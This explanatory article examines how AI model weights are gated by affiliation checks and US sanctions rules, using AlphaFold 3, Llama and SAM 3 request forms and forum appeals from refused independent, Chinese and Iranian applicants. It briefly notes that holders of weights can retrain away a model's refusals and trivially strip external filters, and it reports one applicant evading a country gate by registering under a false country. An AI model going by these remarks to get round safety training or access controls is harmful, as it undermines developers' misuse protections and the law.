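# Affiliation Requirements for Access to AI Model Weights and the Exclusion of Independent and Global South Researchers

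## What is affiliation-based vetting for model weights?

Affiliation-based vetting is the practice of releasing an AI model's weights only to people who belong to an organisation that the gatekeeper recognises. The gatekeeper is the developer, platform or other body that decides on requests for the weights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, some never share them, and others provide copies on request after checking who the applicant is and why they want them. This checking process is weight vetting, and its usual form is an affiliation check.

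Checking affiliation takes little effort, but it turns away people who have done nothing wrong. An independent researcher, someone with no post at a university, company, government body or research institute, has no employer to name on the form. A lecturer at a small university in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania) may truthfully name an institution that the reviewer doesn't recognize. An applicant in a sanctioned country may be denied access even with a well-known employer.

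### What a copy of the weights allows

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a model's weights as the parameters that adjust how it prioritises different aspects of its input. It treats them as the part that matters most for governance, because they hold the result of training, which is the expensive step. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Someone with a copy of the weights avoids that cost. They can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves, for instance to make it work in a minority language. They can also run it on their own machine, so that sensitive data never goes to another company's server.

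Plenty of research doesn't require access to model weights. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of a researcher studying whether an application discriminates unlawfully, who may need only inputs and outputs. It also quotes a commenter who says that an auditor assessing the damage a thief could do with a stolen model would need everything the thief would have, including the parameters. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Position Paper* that if models are going to become more dangerous, safety researchers most need deep access in the years before that happens, and an overly strict gatekeeper would waste those years.

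Developers worry about the same freedom that makes weights useful to researchers. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but a person with the weights can undo this with further training. External filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are even easier to remove; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling them as trivial.

Nobody can take back a copy of the weights once someone has downloaded it. A hosting platform can delete the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a re-hosted copy or use one already saved to disk. The developer also cannot force a fix onto existing copies. Licence terms offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although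 the licence explicitly prohibited it.

A gatekeeper for model weights can decide only once, before the download. The decision has to be about the applicant, who has not yet done anything with the model.

### Open release, gated repositories and hosted access

Under open release, anyone can download the weights, but not everyone can use them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from practical access to it. It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest models, on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end graphics processors, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion parameters, could run on a personal computer.

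With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and the user sends it requests, usually through an application programming interface (API). Some providers also let API users fine-tune the model. The provider can monitor traffic, close accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once. NTIA presents APIs as a way to give researchers access at lower risk to the developer.

A gated repository is a model page whose files a user can download only after the owner, or the owner's software, approves a request. It is a compromise between the other two only at the application stage, because the gate controls who gets the files from that page but not what happens to them afterward. Once approved, the user has an ordinary copy, with all the technical freedom of an open release.

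Developers sometimes combine all of these. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) covers three models. The smallest, with 5 billion parameters, is open to download, and the card lists independent researchers among its intended users. The 10-billion and 27-billion versions are available through licences or an API. Only organisations that pass a deployment, security and policy review can run either on their own machines, and the card lists no equivalent route for individuals.

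Most open weights are distributed through the Hugging Face Hub, a website that now hosts more than 2 million models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the Hub's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that gated models accounted for a little over 3.6% of downloads, up from roughly nothing before 2023. In their 2025 breakdown, about two thirds of that share went to models whose users had to accept conditions, and the rest to models whose users also had to share information. The share is small, but it includes Meta's popular Llama series, and download counts leave out people who were refused access. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of user discussions on Hugging Face, found that 85 posts about access and licensing concerned permission to use a model, while 47 asked for a citable identifier and 5 were about licence terms.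 These posts suggest that some users had trouble getting access, but they don't show how often requests were refused.

### How a gated request works on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* describes the procedure for restricting access to a model. Gating is off until the model's owner turns it on and chooses automatic or manual approval. Under automatic approval, the default, anyone who shares a username and email address gets the files immediately, and the owner gets a list of names. Under manual approval, the owner reviews each request or writes a script to do it.

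The owner also designs the form. Besides the username and email, it can include text boxes, tick-boxes, a date, a menu of options and a list of countries. Hugging Face offers a sample form with a box for the applicant's company, a country list, a menu of purposes and a tick-box for agreeing to non-commercial use. An affiliation check requires only the company box, which is free text, and how much the answer matters depends on who reads it.

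Applicants must be logged in and apply through a browser. They fill in a form, which Hugging Face advises completing as fully as possible, then click to agree and send it. Approval always goes to an individual account, so a university cannot apply once on behalf of its staff. If the owner has chosen manual approval, the request goes on a pending list, and the owner receives an email about it immediately or in a daily batch.

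An accepted applicant can download the files. A refused applicant who returns to the page sees the message "Your request to access this repo has been rejected by the repo's authors." They cannot apply again unless the owner reopens the request. Owners who handle requests through the API can include an optional reason of up to 200 characters. Under Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a feature for paying organisations, a single request covers every model and dataset in a collection, including ones the owner adds later. Owners may withdraw approval at any time without notice, which stops further downloads but does not remove copies the applicant has already downloaded.

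Some owners vet requests through their own websites or forms. Meta took requests on its website when it first released Llama 2, and Google DeepMind has a separate request form for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

The process can be hard for applicants to understand. After being refused access to SAM 3, an image model from Meta, the user hallowheart posted an appeal on the model's page titled *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*. The user gives an affiliation (Harbin Institute of Technology, in China) and a purpose (non-commercial research on robotic manipulation), promises to comply with the licence, and asks whether more information would help. The appeal doesn't include a reason for the refusal, which may have been due to the university's name, the country, or something unrelated to either.

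### Why affiliation stands in for trustworthiness

A gatekeeper wants to know whether an applicant will misuse the weights. Asking applicants about their purpose does not help much, since someone who plans misuse will give the same answer as everyone else. So the gatekeeper relies on a visible trait that tends to accompany trustworthiness, most obviously a job at a known institution.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, make the case for affiliation-based vetting, though they write about hosted biological design tools and not about model weights. They argue that software cannot reliably detect whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so they propose checking the user instead, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Research institutions already vet people when they hire and train them, and again through ethics and biosafety review. The host would therefore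 keep a list of institutions it trusts. A researcher would apply through their own institution, which would confirm their identity, role and purpose and vouch for them. The institution would lose standing with the host if the researcher misused the tool. On this account, the host can infer from an affiliation that somebody has already vetted the researcher and that somebody can be held responsible for misuse.

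The second piece exists only if the institution has agreed to it. Typing a company's name into a form doesn't commit anyone at that company to anything, so a gated repository that merely collects affiliations gets a weaker signal than the one Feldman and colleagues have in mind. They also add two layers to the institutional check: screening outputs and monitoring each user's behaviour over time. They say their scheme depends on the tool staying in a managed environment, because people who run a model locally can bypass the controls. A gatekeeper who hands over weights therefore loses both layers and has to rely on the check made before granting access.

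Their argument about unaffiliated people also applies poorly to language models. Biological designs have little practical effect without laboratory work, which generally requires an institution or a formal collaboration, so they see little reason for someone outside biological research, and with no institution, to use the most dangerous tools alone. They contrast this with general-purpose language models, which a wide range of people use legitimately. Someone who studies a language model needs only a computer and the weights, so the lack of an employer is much weaker evidence that something is wrong.

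Even in biology, affiliation-based vetting is less settled than the proposals suggest. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biological requests a model refuses, recommends keeping some sensitive material available to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It also notes that neighbouring fields verify people by affiliation, but that nobody has systematically done so for AI biosecurity. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise advises developers to use a tiered risk framework.

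A stand-in of this kind can admit a dangerous person who works at a respectable institution. It can also reject an applicant who would have used the weights legitimately, an error called a false refusal.

### Who gets refused

People with no affiliation fail the check because no institution can vouch for them. They include researchers who choose to work independently, people between posts, and retired academics. Their skill and track record count only if whoever grants access considers something other than affiliation.

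Some researchers have an institution to vouch for them, but the gatekeeper does not recognise it. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a host might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research, a history of compliance or an existing relationship with the host. A serious research institute outside the United States could have none of these. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty for start-ups and small biotechnology firms, which often lack the kind of administrative structures a host would trust.

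Country rules and sanctions law exclude people however good their institution is. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to refuse anyone on certain US government lists, including the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and the Commerce Department's Entity List. Some country rules concern licensing or terms of use rather than security. Hugging Face lets model owners block users in the European Union, identified by IP address, when a model's licence or terms forbid distribution there.

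One person can belong to more than one of these groups, but the groups are distinct. In particular, "Global South" is not another name for the sanctioned countries. A lecturer in Ghana, for example, faces no general embargo, so a gatekeeper that rejects her because it doesn't recognize her university can reverse that decision immediately. It may have no such discretion when sanctions law bars an applicant.

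### Commercial reasons for a gate

Security is only one reason for restricting access. NTIA says outside access can put both trade secrets and controls against misuse at risk, and it cites security and privacy as reasons to vet researchers. Özcan and colleagues accept protecting a competitive advantage as a legitimate reason to withhold parts of a model. Longpre and colleagues expect the incentive to restrict access to grow as models become larger and more commercially valuable.

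Hugging Face's gating tools serve these purposes just as well. An owner can make approval depend on a payment, limit use to non-commercial work, or open an early research model to a few people before a wider release, which Hugging Face describes as a common use of gating. A rejected applicant can get the same one-sentence notice whether the owner is turning down a competitor's employee or fears a biological attack. A letter from a respected university might change the mind of an owner who fears an attack, but it would not help the competitor's employee.

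## What happens when someone without an institution asks for weights?

The outcome depends partly on the developer's request form. Google DeepMind shares the weights of AlphaFold 3 only with people who name a non-commercial organisation they belong to, so someone with no organisation cannot truthfully complete the request. Meta's forms for the Llama language models and the image model SAM 3 have a free-text affiliation box, where applicants can write anything. But some people who wrote "independent" or "student" report that they were rejected almost immediately, without a reason.

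### The AlphaFold 3 request form

Access to AlphaFold 3 is restricted mainly for commercial reasons. When Google DeepMind announced the model in May 2024, it offered access only through a hosted server that at first allowed ten predictions a day. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, more than 1,000 scientists had signed a letter of protest by the end of that month, largely because the paper was published without code. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance scientists' access against drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off. Biosecurity seems to have mattered less. GEN reports that John Jumper, one of the model's senior authors, told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits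 to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk.

Google DeepMind released the weights that November, on request and for non-commercial use. The first page of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form has seven boxes, all compulsory:

- an organisational email address (the example is a university one)
- the address of a Google account, which serves as the login for the download
- the applicant's full name
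- their country or region of residence
- the full name of the non-commercial organisation they are affiliated with
- that organisation's country or region
- the organisation's public website or, if it has none, another public page that confirms it exists, such as a LinkedIn page or an official company listing

Boston University's guide for its researchers describes the rest of Google's application. On the second page, Google asks only whether the applicant will give colleagues access to the weights, for instance on a shared computing cluster. The last page is text to read before submitting. Google doesn't ask what the applicant wants to study, what training they have, or who supervises them.

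Google allows only non-commercial organisations, and people acting on their behalf, to use the weights. Its definition covers universities, non-profits, research institutes, government bodies, and educational and journalism organisations. It does not include individuals, even those with no commercial interest. Google aims to reply within two or three business days and has sole discretion over approval.

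### Four applicants

Four hypothetical applicants show where the form stops people. Because of that discretion, Google's final decision on any of them is a guess, but it is clear which fields each can fill in.

A postdoc at a large university can complete the request in a few minutes. Her most likely obstacle is a clerical error. Boston University warns staff who use Outlook for email that Google will reject the request if they enter their university address in the Google account box, and that the university's computing staff cannot intervene afterwards. If she avoids that mistake, she should receive a download link within hours or days.

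An unaffiliated safety researcher can't complete the form as intended, because she has no organisational email address for the first box and no organisation to name later. She could type "independent" to get past the software, but she still wouldn't be eligible, because she is neither a non-commercial organisation nor acting for one. This applies even if she is unpaid and plans to publish all of her research. She would qualify if she found a university willing to have her do the work on its behalf.

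A lecturer at a small college who uses a personal email address is eligible, because Google counts educational bodies as non-commercial, but she lacks proof that she teaches there. The college's website shows that the college exists, but the email address is the only item on the form that ties a person to an organisation. A reviewer could look for her name on the college's staff page, but Google doesn't promise to do that. Her request can be truthful and nearly complete and still fail because she couldn't fill in the email field as instructed.

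Even a small volunteer group belongs to a category that Google accepts if it is registered as a non-profit. It doesn't need a website, because an official listing will do. Members with an email address at the group's own domain can fill in every field on the form, though Google can still refuse them the weights. Members who use personal addresses face the same problem as the lecturer.

The volunteers qualify because they have registered as an organisation, and they need not be better or more careful scientists than the safety researcher. If she and two friends founded a non-profit next month, she would have an organisation to name, though her project and skills would be the same. Requiring an organisation is a defensible way to keep use non-commercial, because Google can look up a non-profit's legal status but can't easily check an individual's promise not to sell anything. The rule still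 excludes more people than that purpose strictly requires, since Google could ask individuals to sign the same non-commercial terms and accept somewhat weaker enforcement. It would make little sense as a test of who is safe, and Google doesn't present it as one.

The arrangement has changed little since 2024. In June 2026, the code page for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* still linked to the same form for requesting the weights. The code now has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, although the form still describes an older, non-commercial one. Anyone may therefore use the code, but it can't make predictions without the weights, and the affiliation check now applies only to those. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* has the same list of eligible organisations for a newer model that interprets DNA sequences.

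### Requests for Llama and SAM 3

Meta does not publish a comparable rule. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, as of August 2026, describes Llama as broadly available to developers through Meta's website and a long list of hosting companies, and mentions no affiliation requirement. It gives an email address for researchers and institutions whose planned use the licence forbids or leaves unclear, and offers to consider those requests case by case. That address is for questions about the licence, and Meta describes no appeal for someone whose request for the weights it has turned down.

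SAM 3 finds and outlines every object in an image or video that matches a short text description. Its code is public, but Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, in *SAM 3*, tell users to request the weights on Hugging Face. One user's re-uploaded copy of the model, *sam3 / README.md*, preserves the settings of Meta's request form. Applicants give their name, date of birth, country and affiliation, pick a job title from a menu (student, research graduate, AI researcher, AI developer or engineer, reporter, other) and accept the licence. The form also records their location from their IP address, but it has no field for the intended use. People whom Meta refuses often write careful public appeals describing their project, which must be the first chance many of them have had to mention it.

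The fullest set of complaints about access to Llama is a Hugging Face discussion titled *Rejected and No Way of Resubmitting?*, mostly about version 3.3. The person who started it had entered "Student" as an affiliation instead of the university's name, and could find no way to appeal. A student in California gave the same sort of answer for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and received both, but was automatically rejected for 3.3. Another user's answer failed for 3.2 but succeeded for 3.3.

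One applicant in that discussion applied again with the university's name in the affiliation box, changed nothing else on the form, and got access. This looks like the best evidence in the thread that the affiliation answer matters. However, the applicant was replying to a tip about Meta's own download site and may also have switched sites, which could have made the difference by itself. *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* describes getting the model from Meta directly after failing on Hugging Face, and doesn't mention changing anything.

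A member of Meta's Llama team then replied to the complaints, "We had some issue with download flow. We have fixed it yesterday," and asked people to resubmit their requests. One applicant could find no button for this, and someone later suggested first deleting the old request in the account settings. After the announced fix, one new request stayed pending, and another person, who had written "Independent" and was not in a restricted country, reported an instant denial. In *Granting access to Llama models*, an applicant who had left the affiliation blank tried to cancel the pending request so as to add one, but got an error message. Hugging Face's support staff referred the applicant back to the discussion board.

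Other applicants posted similar accounts in separate threads. In *Access request rejected for meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, a hobbyist in the United States who had given "Independent Developer" as an affiliation appealed the rejection and promised non-commercial use. In *First Day Here—Rejected for Llama 8B Access*, a start-up founder who had entered "Independent" wondered whether that was the reason for the refusal. In *Got rejected because I didn't fill the Affiliation field*, a student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem blamed the rejection on accidentally leaving the field empty, and said Meta had approved requests for other repositories in which the student had named the university.

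A self-taught student in France wrote the most pointed complaint, *Systematic rejection for Llama models access*. The student was taking paid online courses that required Llama, and was rejected for every variant of Llama 3.0 and 3.1 they requested, once in under 30 seconds. They asked Meta whether it required an institutional affiliation, since the licence doesn't mention one. Nobody from Meta answered in the thread.

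The SAM 3 appeals are similar. *Request to reconsider access to facebook/sam3* comes from an independent researcher with no university or company, who wanted to pick out microorganisms in microscope images and thought their answer about affiliation might have caused the rejection. *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access* comes from another independent researcher, who wanted to label pictures of industrial materials. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an independent developer in China published a project page and a code repository so that Meta could verify the work, then found that Hugging Face would not accept a corrected application. The developer's country may have mattered more to the rejection than the lack of an employer.

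Meta's silence may be partly due to how Hugging Face handles rejections. Someone who helps run several gated medical models wrote on Hugging Face's forum that the website gave owners nowhere to enter a reason for rejecting a request. Even when an owner included a reason through the API, the applicant saw only the standard rejection notice. The poster was rejecting people for errors in their forms, such as missing details of ethics training, and had no good way to tell them what to correct.

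### What the complaints can and cannot establish

These threads show that Meta has refused access to some people without institutions, and that at least a few of the refusals came too fast for anyone to have read the request. The applicants did not learn why they were refused, and the threads do not establish that lacking an institution was the cause.

Judging by their titles, roughly a third of the threads in Hugging Face's list of discussions about SAM 3 are requests for access or complaints about a refusal. Access is therefore a common grievance among people who post, but this doesn't show how common refusals are, because people who get the files within a minute have no reason to start a thread about it. Many people do get access. Meta's *SAM 3.1* page, still gated in August 2026, showed 79,176 downloads in the previous month. One person can download a model many times, so this isn't a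 count of approved applicants, and an approval rate would also require the number of refusals. Meta could calculate that rate, since Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that owners can see lists of the users they have accepted and rejected.

Applicants with institutional affiliations have also been rejected. A developer at a US university applied once through Meta's site and once through Hugging Face, and described two rejections in *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*. The emails referred to Llama 2, which the developer hadn't requested. A researcher at the chip company AMD, whom Meta had approved for earlier Llama models, posted *request rejected so re-requesting for access*. When a PhD student at Texas A&M University asked about a refusal on another Meta repository, in *Can I ask why I was rejected*, Meta's staff replied that it had nothing to do with the student and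 granted access. At least some of these rejections were therefore errors, and an independent applicant who met the same error would naturally have blamed their lack of affiliation.

A refusal in under 30 seconds suggests that a script made the decision, although a regular helper on the Hugging Face forum maintained that Meta employees decide each request by hand. A script might reject vague affiliations, but it might equally check the country, IP address or date of birth, and an outsider who sees only the result cannot tell which.

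The appeals may also differ from the original forms. Someone who signs an appeal "Independent Researcher" may have entered a different affiliation, or none, on the original form, and several of these applicants concede that their first application was incomplete. In *Request to reset rejected SAM3 access status*, a student at Peking University reported a rejection for a request they did not remember making. One possible explanation is an earlier request for a related model in the same gated collection.

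One applicant for SAM 3 started a discussion titled "Instant approval achieved merely by switching affiliation to a US university", which received 27 thumbs-ups. If the claim is accurate, it is good evidence that the affiliation box affects the decision. It doesn't isolate the effect of having no institution, because naming a US university could also change what Meta infers about the applicant's country. A proper test would submit pairs of requests from the same country in the same week, identical except that one names a university and the other says "independent". Technical faults certainly explain some of the Llama refusals. A rule against vague affiliations remains only a plausible explanation for others until someone runs such a test or Meta publishes its criteria.

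### What refused applicants did next

For many Llama applicants, refusal was an annoyance they could work around. The student in France switched to Qwen 8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued the course. Other forum users recommended Mistral's models or the copies of Llama that the company Unsloth publishes without requiring approval. In *Hugging Face Gated Community*, where applicants in Singapore and the United States compared unexplained refusals, one regular had used Unsloth's copies from the start because getting permission was too much trouble.

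These copies may be legal, because Meta allows people to redistribute Llama if they include the licence and an attribution notice. Somebody whom Meta turned away may therefore find the same weights on another page, but they have to trust whoever made the copy. One person in the Llama 3.3 discussion noted that some applicants were now getting the model from other sources. They asked anyone with the official files to post a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does, so that people could confirm that nobody had altered their copy. SAM 3 also circulates informally, as the re-uploaded copy with Meta's form settings shows.

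Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the work. Someone learning to build a chatbot can use almost any language model of about the right size. But someone studying how Llama 3.1 behaves needs Meta's files or an exact copy, and can't use Qwen or a newer Llama instead. *Resubmit Model Card for LLaMA 3.1 / 3.2 on Hugging Face* comes from someone who had approval for version 3.3 and was still trying to get the two earlier ones. This person had written to Meta's contact address and on the discussion pages, and had received no reply.

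Applicants who are refused the AlphaFold 3 weights have fewer options. Google forbids anyone to share the weights outside their organisation and puts a request-specific identifier in each file. The hosted server remains open for non-commercial use, but it handles a narrower range of small molecules and chemical modifications than the downloadable model, and in November 2024 it allowed 20 predictions a day. Roland Dunbrack, a professor at the Fox Chase Cancer Center who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature*, told GEN that a server like this suits a cell biologist with a few proteins to check. Method developers need to run far more calculations than it permits.

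The other option is to rebuild the model. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, whose group had already made OpenFold, a trainable version of AlphaFold 2, told GEN in 2024 that the group had begun to reproduce AlphaFold 3 from its published description. OpenFold3 followed in 2025, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies had teamed up to train it further on their own data. With an open model like this, an independent researcher who needs to predict structures in bulk may not need Google's weights. It is less useful for studying AlphaFold 3's own errors, because the two models may make different mistakes.

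## How do sanctions and country rules exclude qualified researchers?

US law requires some refusals. It forbids American companies, including Meta, Google and Hugging Face, to supply certain countries, people and organisations. Depending on the rule, applicants can be excluded because of where they live, their citizenship or their employer. A good scientist at a well-known university can be refused on any of these grounds, sometimes because the university itself is restricted.

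### Sanctions, lists and export controls

The broadest rules are comprehensive sanctions on a country, such as those on Iran. The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2012) bar Americans and American companies from supplying goods, technology or services to Iran or its government without authorisation. The ban covers giving something away, and also sending it to a person in a third country when the sender has reason to know that it is meant for Iran.

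The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, also keeps a list of people and organisations called Specially Designated Nationals. Americans generally may not provide funds, goods or services to those listed, wherever they live. Under the Iran regulations, the same restriction applies to the Iranian government and Iranian banks, even if they aren't on the list.

Export controls are a separate system, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Ordinary software can go to most of the world without one. The main exceptions are embargoed countries and organisations on the department's Entity List, which includes some Chinese universities.

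Developers also add their own conditions. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025), which covers an image model, prohibits military, nuclear and espionage uses. It also requires users to confirm that they are "not the target of Trade Controls", which it defines to include United Nations, European Union, United Kingdom and United States sanctions. The licence doesn't make clear whether a lecturer in Tehran who is on no sanctions list counts as a "target".

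### Residence, nationality and employer

Whether the Iran embargo applies depends mainly on where a person is. It covers a German citizen living in Tehran but generally not an Iranian citizen working at a university in Nairobi, unless the gatekeeper has reason to think the weights are going to Iran. Rejecting the Nairobi researcher for holding an Iranian passport would go further than the embargo requires.

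A researcher's employer can matter wherever the researcher is. The Iran regulations bar supply to the country's government, which may well include public universities. An American gatekeeper could therefore still have a problem supplying weights to a professor from such a university who is spending a year in Turkey. The Entity List also applies by organisation, so it might block a French visiting researcher who wants weights for a project at a listed university, but it does not bar a Chinese citizen at an unlisted one.

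Nationality matters most under export controls, which can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Few weights are currently controlled, so this rule is rarely the reason a download is refused, but it did lead to the shutdown of two hosted models in June 2026.

A gatekeeper using a short form will struggle to distinguish the applicant's country from the organisation's. The AlphaFold 3 form asks for each separately, but Meta's form for SAM 3 has a single country field. Meta also asks for a name and date of birth, which companies normally use to screen people against sanctions lists, so it may be collecting affiliations partly to screen employers. If so, Meta could refuse some applicants because of their affiliation, even though the same field helps others appear trustworthy.

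### How a gate can change a model's legal status

Software that anyone can get is largely outside US export controls. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website or offering a subscription to any individual who wants one. The exceptions cover some encryption software and files for making guns, and have little to do with model weights.

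A model that anyone can download fits this description well, but a gated model may not. AlphaFold 3 seems to fit neither part of the description, since Google chooses who receives the weights and forbids them to share the files outside their organisation. Llama is harder to classify because Meta decides who can download the files from its own page but lets those people redistribute them on certain terms. A gated repository that automatically approves everyone who leaves an email address is closer still to the open subscription in the rule. The rule doesn't mention gated repositories, so these middle cases are a matter of interpretation.

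If weights with restricted access came under the EAR, most applicants could still receive ordinary weights without a licence. But the developer would need a licence to send them to a university on the Entity List, which it would not need if the weights were published. A developer that restricted access for purely commercial reasons could therefore acquire a legal duty to turn away applicants from listed universities unless it obtained a licence.

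If the ungated copies of Llama on other companies' pages count as published, the identical weights on Meta's gated page probably do too. Meta's lawyers might answer that the licence applies to every copy and limits who may use it, which is itself a restriction on dissemination. Because the question is unsettled, a cautious gatekeeper will probably refuse the applicant.

### The exemption for informational materials

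US sanctions have an exemption for information. Under the Iran regulations in the eCFR, none of the prohibitions apply to the export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format or medium and whether or not the exchange is commercial. The exemption comes from the statute behind the sanctions, so OFAC can't simply withdraw it.

The exemption covers model weights only if they meet two further conditions. First, they must already exist in full when the transaction takes place. Finished weights meet this condition, but weights that an American company fine-tuned to order for a client in Tehran would not. Second, the export must not involve software that is subject to the EAR. Weights that count as published are outside the EAR, so they meet this condition. Weights behind a selective gate may be subject to the EAR, in which case the developer could lose the exemption as well.

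The definition of informational materials in another sanctions programme supports the same conclusion. *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306* excludes items under certain export controls, including software "that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that the Iran exclusion doesn't cover weights, because it is mostly about software and the Commerce Department's 2025 rule on weights classified them as technology. But a downloaded model usually comes with some code, so this argument may not help much.

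Even openly published weights may not qualify as information under the sanctions exemption, because they are long lists of numbers that nobody reads, and their value lies in what a computer does with them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. The exemption has its own wording, separate from constitutional law, but a court applying it would also have to decide what kind of thing weights are. The exemption therefore gives a developer a reasonable argument for serving researchers in Iran, but not the certainty a company lawyer would want before approving a request.

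### US controls on weights since 2025

For a time the United States had an export control specifically for model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted models whose weights were widely available and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. It allowed companies based in the US and some allied countries to export the controlled weights to most places, but not to countries under a US arms embargo.

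The next administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (May 13, 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". But the rule remained on the books, because an announcement can't repeal a regulation. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to remove it.

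Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that Commerce finally removed most of the old rule on November 19, 2026, through a new rule. The removal included 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights, so that entry no longer gives gatekeepers a reason to refuse anyone. Even before then, it could not have explained the refusals for SAM 3, because an image model of that size is far below the threshold.

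The same November rule did restrict hardware by country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Commerce says it is concerned that the chips could be diverted. A Brazilian university can still download open weights freely, but may find it harder to get the machines needed to run the largest models.

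### Refusals linked to Iran and China

In the clearest complaint from Iran, *Banned for Iranian People* (2024), MustafaLotfi described being refused a Llama model after truthfully selecting Iran on the form. Another user replied that Meta was only following US law and cited the Iran regulations. Meta did not comment, so that explanation is a guess, but a good one, because an American company could hardly claim not to know where the files were going after an applicant had selected Iran.

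Honesty put MustafaLotfi at a disadvantage. The applicant pointed out that it would have been easy to choose another country or ask a friend abroad to download the files, and then reported registering again from a second account with a different country. By that report, the gate delayed the applicant by about an hour. Someone less willing to lie, or more worried about the consequences, would have gone without the files. The friend's help might also be illegal, since the sanctions cover indirect supply by any American.

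The United States has no comprehensive embargo on China, but the law could still explain a refusal there if the applicant's employer is on the Entity List. This could apply to two of the universities named in appeals over SAM 3. The Commerce Department added Harbin Institute of Technology to the list in 2020 over its purchases of American items for military programmes. A user called hallowheart named that university when asking Meta to reconsider. The department added the University of Science and Technology of China in May 2024 over quantum technology. An applicant from there, clusternlh, wanted to use SAM 3 to track robot arms in generated videos, partly for a contest at a robotics conference, and offered to supply more information about the research.

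Even for these two, the law explains a refusal only if the EAR covers SAM 3's weights, which depends on whether the weights count as published despite the gate. It also depends on who counts as the recipient, since a student might want the model for a personal project. But both applicants named the university and described research, so a cautious reviewer would probably treat the university as the end user. If they hadn't named it, the reviewer would have had no listed organisation to find.

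Other Chinese applicants also reported rejections that the Entity List doesn't seem to explain. Ding, a master's student in computer vision at North China Electric Power University, wanted SAM 3 for non-commercial research and was given no reason for the rejection (*Request for Manual Review of SAM 3 Access Application*). Neither that university nor Peking University, where another rejected applicant studied, appears to be on the list. stone0218 applied on behalf of a media company in Chongqing that planned to track characters and props in short video dramas (*reset of SAM 3.1 access request*). The independent 3D developer liangzi001 had no employer that could have been listed.

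For this last group, US law doesn't seem to require a refusal. Meta may block China as company policy, or its software may reject forms for reasons unrelated to country. The appeals don't show which explanation is correct, and they include no comparison with Chinese applicants whom Meta approved. Several of these applicants evidently suspected trade controls, since they promised in advance not to use the model for weapons, surveillance or the military.

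More employers may come to count against an applicant. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule extending some of its lists to affiliates of listed organisations, such as a start-up owned by a listed university. It then suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, and may extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A gatekeeper applying the rule would have to find out who owns an applicant's employer, which is hard to do from a free-text affiliation box.

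### GitHub's licence for Iran

The US Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can license activity that its sanctions would otherwise forbid. The best precedent for AI developers is GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, which restricted accounts in Iran in 2019. In January 2021, GitHub announced that OFAC had licensed it to offer developers in Iran its full service, including private and paid accounts. GitHub had spent about two years persuading the government.

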